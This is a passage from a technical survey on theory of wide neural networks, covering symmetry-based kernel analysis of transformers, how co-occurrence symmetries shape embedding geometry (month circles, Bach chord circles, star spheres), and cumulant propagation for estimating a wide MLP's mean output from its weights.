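A transformer tells positions apart by adding a position encoding, a vector that depends only on the position, to each token's vector. In this model, the encodings of the context positions start as independent random vectors and are then trained. Exchanging the encodings of two context positions gives another network that was equally likely at the start, and no other weights depend on the position. Reordering the context tokens of two sequences in the same way therefore leaves the kernel, which is the average product of their outputs, unchanged. The final token is an exception because the prediction is made at its position.

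The kernel has a simple formula if we replace the softmax with division by the sequence length (linear attention) and leave out the hidden layer's nonlinearity. For two long sequences X and Y with the same final token, it is proportional to

Σ_a Σ_b (m_ab + δ_ab)²

where a and b run over the context positions. m_ab is 1 if X has the same token at position a as Y has at position b, and δ_ab is 1 if a = b. Otherwise they are 0. A token that appears in both sequences thus adds 4 if it is at the same position in both and 1 if it is not. Reordering both sequences in the same way only changes the order of the terms in the sum.

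### Which functions of two tokens come first

With two context tokens, each of them A or B, there are four possible sequences. The formula gives these similarities:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| AB | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| BA | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| BB | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |

We can split any function of two tokens into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the tokens swap places, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign:

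f(x, y) = ½[f(x, y) + f(y, x)] + ½[f(x, y) − f(y, x)]

If all four sequences are equally likely, the kernel has the following eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues are scaled to add up to 1.

| Function | AA | AB | BA | BB | Symmetry | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | symmetric | 6/9 |
| Count of As minus count of Bs | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | symmetric | 2/9 |
| Order | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | antisymmetric | 1/9 |
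| Same or different | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | symmetric | 0 |

With noise variance σ², learning half of a component with eigenvalue λ takes σ²/λ examples, so the network needs 4.5σ² examples to learn half of the count and 9σ² to learn half of the order. If the target is "the first token is A", the network learns how many As there are before it learns where they are. The gap widens in longer sequences, because with L context tokens the eigenvalue of the count is L/2 + 1 times that of a difference between two positions, or 51 times for L = 100.

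The last row shows that a symmetric function is not always easy to learn. Whether the two tokens are the same does not depend on their order, but this network cannot represent that function because linear attention without a nonlinear hidden layer produces only sums over the context tokens.

The eigenvalue for order comes entirely from the position encodings. Without them, the formula loses the term δ_ab, the rows for AB and BA become identical, and the eigenvalue falls to 0. With independent random encodings, the network can learn order, but the kernel still treats all reorderings alike. Encodings that start out more similar for neighbouring positions would break this symmetry, because δ_ab would become a function of the distance between a and b. Lavie and colleagues also point out that the argument requires the symmetry only before training, so the trained encodings can differ as much as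 the task requires.

### Longer sequences

The reorderings of L tokens form the symmetric group, whose irreps correspond to the ways of writing L as a sum of whole numbers. Lavie and colleagues prove that when each token is a single yes-or-no variable, only the irreps (L − k, k) occur, with k at most L/2. The simplest functions in such an irrep are products of k differences between tokens, such as (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) for k = 2.

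If the data are symmetric too, so that every order of the same tokens is equally likely, the functions in an irrep share one eigenvalue. As with parities, this eigenvalue can be at most 1 divided by the number of independent functions that share it, which is the irrep's dimension. For 100 context tokens, this gives:

| k | Example | Dimension | Examples needed to learn half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
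| 0 | number of As | 1 | σ² |
| 1 | difference between two positions | 99 | 99σ² |
| 2 | product of two differences | 4,850 | 4,850σ² |
| 3 | product of three differences | 156,750 | 156,750σ² |

For fixed k, the dimension grows like L^k, so the number of examples needed grows at least this fast with the context length. The bound implies that a function with a large k must be hard to learn, but a function with k = 0 may still be hard for other reasons, as with "same or different" above.

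### Predicted and measured learning

To test the predictions, Lavie and colleagues generated sequences of two symbols from a process that alternates between two hidden states. One state produces the first symbol with probability p and the other with probability q, and both vary from sequence to sequence. The network has to predict the probability of the next symbol. Symbols at odd and even positions are drawn with different probabilities, so the data are symmetric only under reorderings within the odd positions and within the even ones.

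This smaller symmetry was still enough to solve the network with linear attention. The functions the network can represent form a space of 2L + 2 dimensions. All but six belong to irreps whose eigenvalues follow directly from the symmetry, and the eigenvalues for the other six come from two 3 × 3 matrices. The part of the target that the network can learn lies in these six dimensions, where the smallest eigenvalues shrink like 1/L. The network should therefore need a number of examples proportional to L to make full use of a longer context.

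The predicted learning curves agreed well with exact Gaussian-process regression as the number of examples and the context length varied. They also agreed on test data unlike the training data, where p and q were drawn from the range 0 to 1 after training on two ranges only 0.03 wide. However, the comparison mainly tests the approximations used to solve the regression, because exact regression already assumes infinite width.

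A more direct test used a finite network with linear attention and a nonlinear hidden layer, trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on 8,000 sequences. Its outputs matched those of the infinitely wide network. It was trained on values of p and q below 0.4 and generalised to larger values, with performance declining slightly only from about 0.8. This is encouraging for small networks, but Lavie and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for large transformers.

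For softmax attention, they computed the kernel's eigenvalues numerically at several context lengths. The eigenvalues for k = 0 did not shrink with L, and those for k = 1 shrank like 1/L, the slowest rate that the dimensions allow. With softmax, the number of examples needed to learn this target should therefore not grow with L. A fully connected network would need a number proportional to L, because its kernel gives the count the same eigenvalue as every other linear function of the tokens.

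### Is natural text symmetric?

Word order matters in language, so the assumption of symmetric data looks unrealistic. Lavie and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 passages of 101 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split each word's positions into Fourier modes and, for each frequency, made a table of the correlations between all pairs of words. Reorderings mix all the nonzero frequencies, which together form the irrep with k = 1, so in perfectly symmetric text the tables for these frequencies would be identical. Only the table for frequency zero could differ.

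The tables for the nonzero frequencies were indeed very similar to one another and clearly different from the one for frequency zero. As a baseline, the researchers drew words independently, each with the same probability as in WikiText-2, which gives exactly symmetric data. The tables for the nonzero frequencies were more similar in the baseline than in real text, but this difference was small compared with the gap of about 0.6 in cosine similarity between zero and nonzero frequencies.

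This is evidence of an approximate symmetry in simple statistics, not in language as a whole. The test covers only correlations between two tokens, which is enough for functions that are linear in the context, but grammar and many other patterns depend on combinations of several words. Some of the similarity is also unavoidable, because each word's correlation with itself at the same position adds the same amount at every frequency, whatever the word order.

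*Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (Lavie and Ringel, 2024) shows that part of the theory still holds when the data are not symmetric. It calculates the eigenvalues on a hypothetical symmetric dataset and uses them to bound what the network can learn from the real one. If the target is an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ on the symmetric dataset, learning it takes at least about σ²/(λ⟨φ²⟩) examples, where ⟨φ²⟩ is the average of φ² over the real training data.

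The bound measures success on the imaginary, symmetric dataset. Suppose the target is the parity of an even number of inputs, but in the real data all the inputs are always equal. The parity is then always 1, so a network can fit the data perfectly by always answering 1. Its errors on the symmetric dataset show that it has not learned parity. Lavie and Ringel also give conditions under which their measure bounds the error on the real data. For transformers, their method predicts that learning to copy a token from elsewhere in the context takes many examples.

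### Attention that learns

The predictions so far describe the lazy limit, in which each head's attention scores stay essentially random and the kernel averages over them. They cover which functions are easy to learn, but not which features a trained transformer forms. In trained language models, some heads specialise. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information from each token to the next position.

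In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to a limit with feature learning and explained how such a copying head forms. Their network has a single head with infinitely long vectors and must output the preceding token at every position of a random sequence. Guided by the symmetry, they describe the head's attention pattern as a mixture of equal attention to all positions and attention to the preceding position alone. The strengths of these two patterns are the order parameters, and Bayesian training gives an action for them.

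With linear attention, the head at first contributes nothing. In the main example, it goes through a continuous phase transition at about 23 training sequences and starts to attend equally to all tokens, which lets the network use token frequencies. The copying pattern appears at around 300 sequences and then sharpens gradually. Softmax attention gives equal weights from the start, since the weights must add up to 1. Its action has two competing minima, and at about 300 sequences the head jumps from nearly equal attention to copying in a first-order transition. For a fixed vocabulary, the number of sequences needed for copying grows like L(ln L)² with softmax attention and like L^(3/2) with linear attention.

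Networks trained with noisy gradient descent or Adam closely followed the predicted order parameters. The predicted boundaries also held when the researchers varied the sequence length and the vocabulary. For linear attention, they reported only the Adam runs that reached the lowest minimum, whereas every run with softmax attention reached it. These results are strong evidence for the theory on the copying task, but they do not yet cover a complete induction head, which needs two layers.

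In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) study a more general network with infinitely many layers, each described by a distribution of heads that changes during training. They prove that, under conditions on the data and the starting weights, gradient descent finds the best possible solution if the initial loss is small enough. They do not show what the heads learn.

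Some restrictions on what transformers can learn may also remain with feature learning. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, ask which algorithms an infinitely wide transformer can learn so well that longer inputs require only a few extra examples. They show that in the lazy limit, any task learned this well must be solvable for most inputs in time that grows little faster than the cube of the input length. If finite networks approach their infinite-width limits quickly enough, the bound falls to roughly the square, with or without feature learning.

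In their experiments, transformers learned sorting and the induction task in this sense but failed to parse a formal grammar, as the bound predicts. The transformers also failed to find shortest paths in graphs, even with 40 layers. The bound does not rule out that task, so something else must make it hard to learn.

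## Word statistics with a symmetry and the shape of embeddings

Lavie and colleagues looked for a symmetry among the positions in a text. Some groups of words also have a symmetry. For example, if we replace every month with the next one, and December with January, the intervals between the months stay the same.

Language models represent some groups of related words as simple shapes. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the activations for weekdays and months lie on circles. The activations for years form an open, rippled curve. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a linear function can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace all three patterns to how often pairs of words appear near each other in text.

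### From word counts to embeddings

A word embedding is a list of d numbers that represents a word. The word2vec method, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, adjusts these lists until words that often appear together have a large dot product and unrelated words have a small one. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The co-occurrence matrix M* contains the relative deviation from independence:

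M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

The entry is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they appear together three times as often, and −2 if they never do. For moderate deviations from chance, it is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j), which is 1.10 when the entry is 1.

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce this logarithm exactly if d were large enough. With a smaller d it has to approximate, and nobody knew which approximation it would learn. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered the question for a simplified loss, which approximates word2vec's loss when the dot products are small. If z is the dot product of words i and j, the pair contributes

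A(z²/4 − z) + B(z²/4 + z)

where A is P_ij and B is P_i P_j, both multiplied by the same weight. Completing the square turns this into

¼(A + B)(z − M*_ij)² + a constant

The weights are chosen so that A + B is the same for every pair of words, which reduces the influence of very common words, much as word2vec does by skipping some of their occurrences. Training then minimises the sum of squared differences between the dot products and the entries of M*. The best solution with d dimensions uses the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, provided these eigenvalues are positive. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's embedding.

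When training starts from very small weights, the embeddings learn these directions one at a time. A direction with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s² is its initial variance, so directions with large eigenvalues appear first. The networks of Marchetti and colleagues learned irreps in a similar sequence. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model closely matched word2vec in how training progressed, which directions it learned and how it scored on standard tests. If the weights make A + B differ between pairs, the solution is generally unknown.

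### Why the months form a circle

Suppose that, apart from how common each month is, the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. Then the entry of M* for any pair of months is a function C of that interval, called the co-occurrence kernel. Karkada and colleagues found that, in Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

To write this as a formula, place the months on a ring of length 2, with positions x from −1 to 1. One month is then a distance of 1/6. The co-occurrence kernel is

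C(Δ) = Σ exp(−|Δ + 2m|/σ), with the sum running over all whole numbers m

where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. The sum is there because "January" near "April" may mean the January before, the one after, or one in a more distant year.

The months' part of M* is circulant, so its eigenvectors are Fourier modes. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a month at position x therefore has the two coordinates

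a_n cos(k_n x) and a_n sin(k_n x), with k_n = πn

up to an overall scale. The amplitudes a_n follow from the co-occurrence kernel. The dot product of two months at distance Δ is Σ a_n² cos(k_n Δ), and it has to equal C(Δ) apart from a constant. So a_n² is the strength of the wave cos(k_n Δ) in C, which is the integral of exp(−|u|/σ) cos(k_n u) over all u. This gives

a_n = √(2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²))

For σ = 1, where each exponential falls by a factor of e over six months, the first three amplitudes are:

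| n | Turns per year | Amplitude, many words on the ring | Amplitude, exactly 12 words | Share of variance, 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 9% |

A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows only the first row, a circle with the months in order. The third direction adds one coordinate from the second row, which rises and falls twice around the circle. If January is at the top of this wave, so is July, while April and October are at the bottom. This bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringles crisp, and further directions add finer ripples.

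### Where large size enters

The embedding dimension d must be at least the rank of M*, the number of independent patterns in the table for the whole vocabulary, so that the dot products can reproduce every entry of M*. We can then study the 12 × 12 block for the months and ignore all other words. Word2vec is a linear network with d hidden units, so this is a condition on its width. A finite network can meet it exactly, unlike the infinite-width limits of earlier sections, and hidden units beyond the rank change nothing. But practical embeddings do not meet it, because they have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words.

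The amplitude formula also assumes many evenly spaced words on the ring, but the 12 months already give almost the same values, as the table shows.

A third assumption of the theorem is that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia matrix about half of them are negative. word2vec normally learns two lists of numbers for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and the embeddings then depend on the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear in this case if the positive and negative parts of M* each have the symmetry, as they approximately do in Wikipedia. But the amplitudes then depend on a different co-occurrence kernel, and computing it requires the entire vocabulary. Their predictions use the simpler kernel, so they match the frequencies and the ratios between amplitudes but usually get the absolute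 amplitudes wrong.

### Tests on months, years and places

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and estimated σ from the counts. The predicted curves closely resembled both the word embeddings and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They also treated each of the 365 calendar dates as one word. Plotting any two coordinates of these words against each other gave the looping curves expected from two sine waves of different frequency. Most of the comparisons are visual, so they are better evidence for the shape of the curves than for their exact amplitudes.

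Years lie on a line instead of a ring. The coordinates are still sines and cosines, and the amplitude formula is the same, but the ends of the line determine the values of k_n. For odd n, these values solve tan(k) = −σk. With σ = 1, the first three values of k_n are 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, so the waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the earliest and the latest year. Their amplitudes are 0.63, 0.41 and 0.28. The first wave spreads the years out in order, the second bends the line into a horseshoe, and the third adds a ripple.

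The embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 followed these waves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that the word statistics for those years differ from those for other years, which weakly breaks the symmetry. In Gemma 2, years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar activations. This similarity comes from the tokenizer, which splits years into single digits, rather than from co-occurrence.

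For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. Because the states do not form a regular grid, the researchers computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, the researchers left out the strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

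### Reading out a year

The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a year or a location. The position x is a straight line, and the probe approximates it by adding up waves, as a Fourier series does. For words on a ring, the share of the variance in x that the best probe misses, when it can use the first R frequencies, is

(6/π²) · (1/(R+1)² + 1/(R+2)² + …)

if there are many words. Each frequency supplies two coordinates. With 2, 10 and 20 coordinates, the probe misses 39%, 11% and 6% of the variance. Over a range of 120 years, these figures correspond to typical errors of about 22, 12 and 8 years. For r coordinates the missing share falls like 1/r, and for positions on a map it falls like 1/√r.

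Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years, tested them on 60 others, and repeated this 100 times. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate as the number of coordinates grew. The error on the other years peaked sharply at 60 coordinates, which often happens when a fit has as many free coefficients as data points. Penalising large coefficients removed the peak. The proof assumes a ring, but the years lie on a line, so the test supports the predicted rate of improvement more than the exact errors.

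### The circle without the month pairs

To test whether the circle came only from the co-occurrence of months with one another, Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries of M* to zero and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the original month–month entries.

They describe the change as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but the experiment differs slightly in that it sets the entries for pairs of months to zero. Removing the sentences would make those entries −2, because two months would never appear together. An entry of zero means that they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, so the month pairs contain no information about the calendar.

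The result depends on having fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. With enough dimensions, the dot products would reproduce the altered matrix, including the zeros, but 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words keep only the strongest patterns, which involve many words at once. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. The time of year is a latent (hidden) variable that affects all these words.

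In their model of this effect, each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its frequency at time t is

P_i · [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g has a peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words occur independently at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j · [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

Here K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The co-occurrence of any two seasonal words, not just two months, therefore depends only on the difference between their times. In this model the symmetry follows from the shared season, so it is no longer a separate assumption.

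Suppose g is a cosine with amplitude 0.5. Then K is a cosine with amplitude 0.125, so words that are most common at the same time of year co-occur 12.5% more often than by chance. With 1,000 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of about 62.5. The block for the 12 months has an eigenvalue of only 0.75, so deleting it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, and the change shrinks as the number of seasonal words grows.

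Other experiments support this explanation. With the month pairs still set to zero, the 12 months and 10 seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not give the right order. When the researchers added words from a list of the 100 most seasonal ones, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words. They had chosen the list by how strongly each word's embedding varied with the months, so its success is not surprising. Randomly chosen words, which are a fairer test, also reduced the error, but more slowly.

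Real text contains many patterns besides the seasons. Karkada and colleagues extended the model by giving each word several yes-or-no properties, such as whether it is royal, that affect co-occurrence independently of the season. The logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio then splits into seasonal and non-seasonal parts, each with its own eigenvectors, so the circle remains.

### Chords in Bach's chorales

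*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theorem from shifts to any finite group and to continuous groups such as rotations. Suppose a group acts on a set of words so that, for any two words, exactly one transformation takes the first to the second. Each word then corresponds to one element g of the group. If M* stays the same when a transformation acts on both words of every pair, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the irrep matrices ρ(g), scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues. The text determines the size of each shape that the group allows. In the networks that learned group operations, irreps appeared because the task was to combine group elements. Here the task doesn't involve combining them, and the group only describes a regularity in the text.

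The symmetry group for the months is the cyclic group of order 12. Storan and colleagues used a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words and first had to separate the month of May from the verb "may", which accounts for most of the word's occurrences. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variance in the co-occurrence table. In the first four dimensions, the average cosine similarity between each month's predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled. A similarity of 1 means the same direction.

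In a more demanding case, the order of the group's transformations matters. Western music has 24 major and minor triads, or three-note chords, one of each kind on each of the 12 notes. Transposition moves all the notes of a chord by the same number of semitones. Inversion here means turning the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor chords. Together, these operations form a group with 24 elements, the same group as the rotations and reflections of a regular 12-sided polygon.

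Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur close together among the roughly 24,000 chords in the 371 Bach chorales. If the co-occurrence table is symmetric under both transposition and inversion, 19 numbers determine it, compared with 300 without any symmetry. These 19 numbers explained 82.2% of the table's variance, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords did as well. Transposition alone explained 83.0% with 26 numbers, so adding inversion removes seven numbers and lowers the explained variance by 0.8 percentage points.

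In the two strongest dimensions, the theory predicts one circle for the major chords and another for the minor ones, with the same radius and centre. The strongest irrep rotates a chord by 150° for each semitone. A fifth, the interval from C to G, is seven semitones, so it rotates a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours. This order is the circle of fifths, which music teachers use to arrange the keys. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.98 in these two dimensions, and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two pairs of dimensions.

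These high values need careful interpretation because, for both months and chords, the researchers computed the embeddings as eigenvectors of the small co-occurrence table and took the sizes of the predicted circles from the same table. Once the table has the symmetry, the match follows mathematically. The new evidence is that Bach's chords have the symmetry. The result is stronger because it carries over to different chorales. A table with the full symmetry, estimated from only 12 chorales, predicted the embeddings of unseen ones with a cosine similarity of 0.89, while the unrestricted table needed about 50 chorales to do as well.

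ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a test case that the theorem doesn't cover. Its third-layer activations showed the same two circles, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for relabelled chords. Storan and colleagues chose this layer because the pattern was especially clear there.

### Stars on a sphere

The directions of stars in the sky form a sphere, and its symmetries are the rotations in three dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open language models unfinished sentences such as "in the night sky X is not far from", with 188 stars, constellations and other objects in place of X. In six of the models, a linear function of the eight strongest directions in the activations predicted the positions of objects left out of the fit. At the best layers, the median error was between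 12° and 21°, about the radius of a typical constellation.

The signal almost disappeared from the strongest directions when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age or temperature. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had chosen their prompts hoping to bring out which objects appear together in text, and they asked whether this co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

Storan and colleagues studied this question. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the counterpart of Fourier modes on a sphere. These come in blocks of 3, 5, 7 and more functions. The first block contains the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, so it gives the shape that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found. The functions in later blocks vary more finely across the sky, like the ripples on the circle of months, and were not part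 of the original finding.

In five of the seven models, the directions followed this order, with the strongest mainly from the first block and the next strongest from the second. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B did not fit. An extra direction among the strongest mostly separated stars from constellations. In Mistral Large 2, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.92 for the first block and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. The symmetry is only approximate. The angle between two objects explained 40% to 58% of the variance in the similarity of their activations in those five models, 24% in Mixtral and 7% in GPT-OSS.

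The link to actual text is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly correlated with closeness in the sky. These four books total 131,000 words and mention 39 objects often enough to use. The cosine similarity was 0.55 for the first block, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. For the second block it was 0.39 against 0.27, only just outside the range expected by chance.

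The researchers selected the books for a correlation with sky positions, so some agreement was to be expected. In their simulations of texts with perfect symmetry, a text of this size typically did no better than the books, while one 32 to 64 times as long matched the language model. A large model was probably trained on that much text about stargazing. But the 17 million words of general Wikipedia text showed no correlation, partly because many star names have other meanings. It is still unknown whether a language model's full training data have the required symmetry.

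It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. GPT-OSS, which has the weakest sphere, gave the coordinates of more than 70% of the objects to within 1° when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for them directly. A model can therefore store the stars' positions in some other way too, and the sphere is much less precise than the answers.

### From word embeddings to deep networks

The theorems cover embeddings that depend only on counts of word pairs. A language model also learns from word order and longer contexts, through many nonlinear layers, and no one has derived the shape of its activations from M*. Karkada and colleagues point to earlier studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones. Later layers might then build on shapes that co-occurrence has already produced. This is plausible, but the match between the shapes doesn't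 establish it. The deletion experiment used only word embeddings, and a similar test for language models would require training one on altered text.

Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, prove a related result for the last layer. Suppose that after "A project starts on Monday and finishes on", the next word is Tuesday in 50% of cases, Wednesday in 30% and Thursday in 20%, and that these percentages move forward by one day when the project starts a day later. Du and colleagues treat the last-layer activations for the seven sentences, one for each starting day, as free variables. They then find the activations and unembedding vectors that best predict the percentages without exceeding a given total size.

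The problem is convex when written in terms of the logits, and it has exactly one solution. Moving every day forward by one gives an equally good solution, which must be the same one. The matrix of logits is therefore circulant, and so are the matrices of dot products among the seven activations and among the seven unembedding vectors. The proof applies when there are at least as many dimensions as words in the cycle, which is easily met with seven weekdays and thousands of dimensions. The unembedding vectors of Mistral-7B approximately show the predicted pattern.

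This result uses the model's actual training objective, predicting the next token, and doesn't need M*. However, it replaces everything below the last layer with free variables. In a real network, the earlier layers have to produce the activations with weights shared across all sentences, and the proof doesn't show that they can do this or that training would lead them to. It also doesn't cover the circles in earlier layers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also starts from next-token prediction and finds that concepts emerge as the principal components of the statistics of the training data.

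The explanation based on word-pair statistics also leaves out context. A word embedding has a single position for "May", whether it means the month or the verb, and this position lies off the circle. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 only the name of the month, May stayed out of place in every layer. When the prompt began with "The month of the year is", May moved closer to its place on the circle from layer to layer. The word-pair statistics are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

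## Estimating a wide network's average output from its weights

Large width can be useful even when the data has no symmetry, because sums over many neurons are nearly Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network made only of ordinary hidden layers, without attention.

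### One network, many inputs

Each network takes N numbers as input, has L hidden layers of N ReLU neurons each, and returns N outputs. Every weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/N, then kept fixed. The input numbers are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to find the mean of each output over these random inputs, given the weights.

The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the outputs. With m samples, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by m. Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many samples.

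Theories of the lazy limit usually fix the inputs and average over random weights, which describes a population of networks. An output weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the mean output over all networks is 0. But in a particular network with one hidden layer, the mean of an output over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below 0, and we need that network's weights to find it.

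### Cumulants

A neuron in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of N activations from the first. These activations vary with the network's input, and most pairs are only weakly correlated, so their weighted sum is nearly Gaussian. The sum is also nearly Gaussian in the lazy limit, but here the randomness comes from the network's input. After the ReLU, the neuron's activation is far from Gaussian, but the next layer again adds up many activations, so its sums are nearly Gaussian too.

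The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order ones are its variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants of a Gaussian are zero, so in other distributions they describe the deviations from a Gaussian. For three quantities with mean 0, the third-order cumulant is the average of their product, which can reveal a dependence that no pair shows. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent random signs (1 or −1 with equal probability), then any two of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are uncorrelated, but the product of all three is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is 1.

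When we add independent quantities, their cumulants add up. Multiplying a quantity by c multiplies its cumulant of order k by c^k. If a neuron adds N independent activations with weights of about 1/√N, its cumulant of order k is therefore about

N · N^(−k/2) = N^(1−k/2)

For N = 256, this gives about 1/16 for the third order and 1/256 for the fourth. In a wide layer, the low-order cumulants therefore summarise the distribution well.

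### From one layer to the next

Cumulant propagation, which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, updates this list of cumulants layer by layer. It starts from the input distribution, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. At the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated mean outputs.

Passing the list through a weight matrix W introduces no error. If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, then the weighted sums have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant has three indices, one for each neuron involved, so W multiplies the table of third-order cumulants three times, once per index. Higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern.

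The ReLU requires an approximation. Take a single neuron whose input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its mean activation is

∫ z exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, with z running from 0 to infinity

The squared activation equals z² for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so its mean is 1/2. The variance of the activation is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. A formula also covers other means and variances of z. For example, if z has mean 0.5 and variance 1, the mean activation is 0.698.

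For two neurons i and j with jointly Gaussian inputs, the covariance of the activations is a series:

Cov[φ(z_i), φ(z_j)] = Σ (1/k!) c_k(i) c_k(j) Cov[z_i, z_j]^k, with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here c_k(i) is the average of the kth derivative of φ over neuron i's inputs. These averages come from the Hermite expansion of φ, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under a Gaussian input. For a ReLU, c₁ is the probability that the neuron is active.

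At width 256, a typical correlation between two different neurons is around 1/16. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the first term of the series is 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so we can stop after the first. A neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the Gaussian variances exactly and use the short series only for pairs of different neurons. They make similar corrections at higher orders. When they removed these corrections, the error no longer shrank as the width grew.

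Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general pattern as alternating between exact steps and steps that simplify the result. Without the simplification, the description of the distribution would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

A small example shows how width reduces the error. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two independent neurons like the one above. This input has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat it as Gaussian, we estimate a mean activation of 0.329, which is 17% higher than the true value of 0.282. With 256 independent neurons, half with a positive weight and half with an equally large negative one, the estimate is about 0.04% too high.

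### Accuracy and cost

The accuracy we want determines K, the highest order of cumulants to track. Wu and colleagues find that the squared error, divided by the variance of the output, shrinks like 1/N^K. A target of about 1/N² thus calls for means and covariances, and 1/N³ also calls for third-order cumulants. A table of order K has N^K entries, but for K of 3 or more they found a factorised form that saves a factor of N in computing time. Leaving out constant factors, the costs for N = 256 are:

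| Highest order K | Squared error | Samples needed for the same error | Cost, in runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/N | 256 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/N² | 65,536 | 256 |
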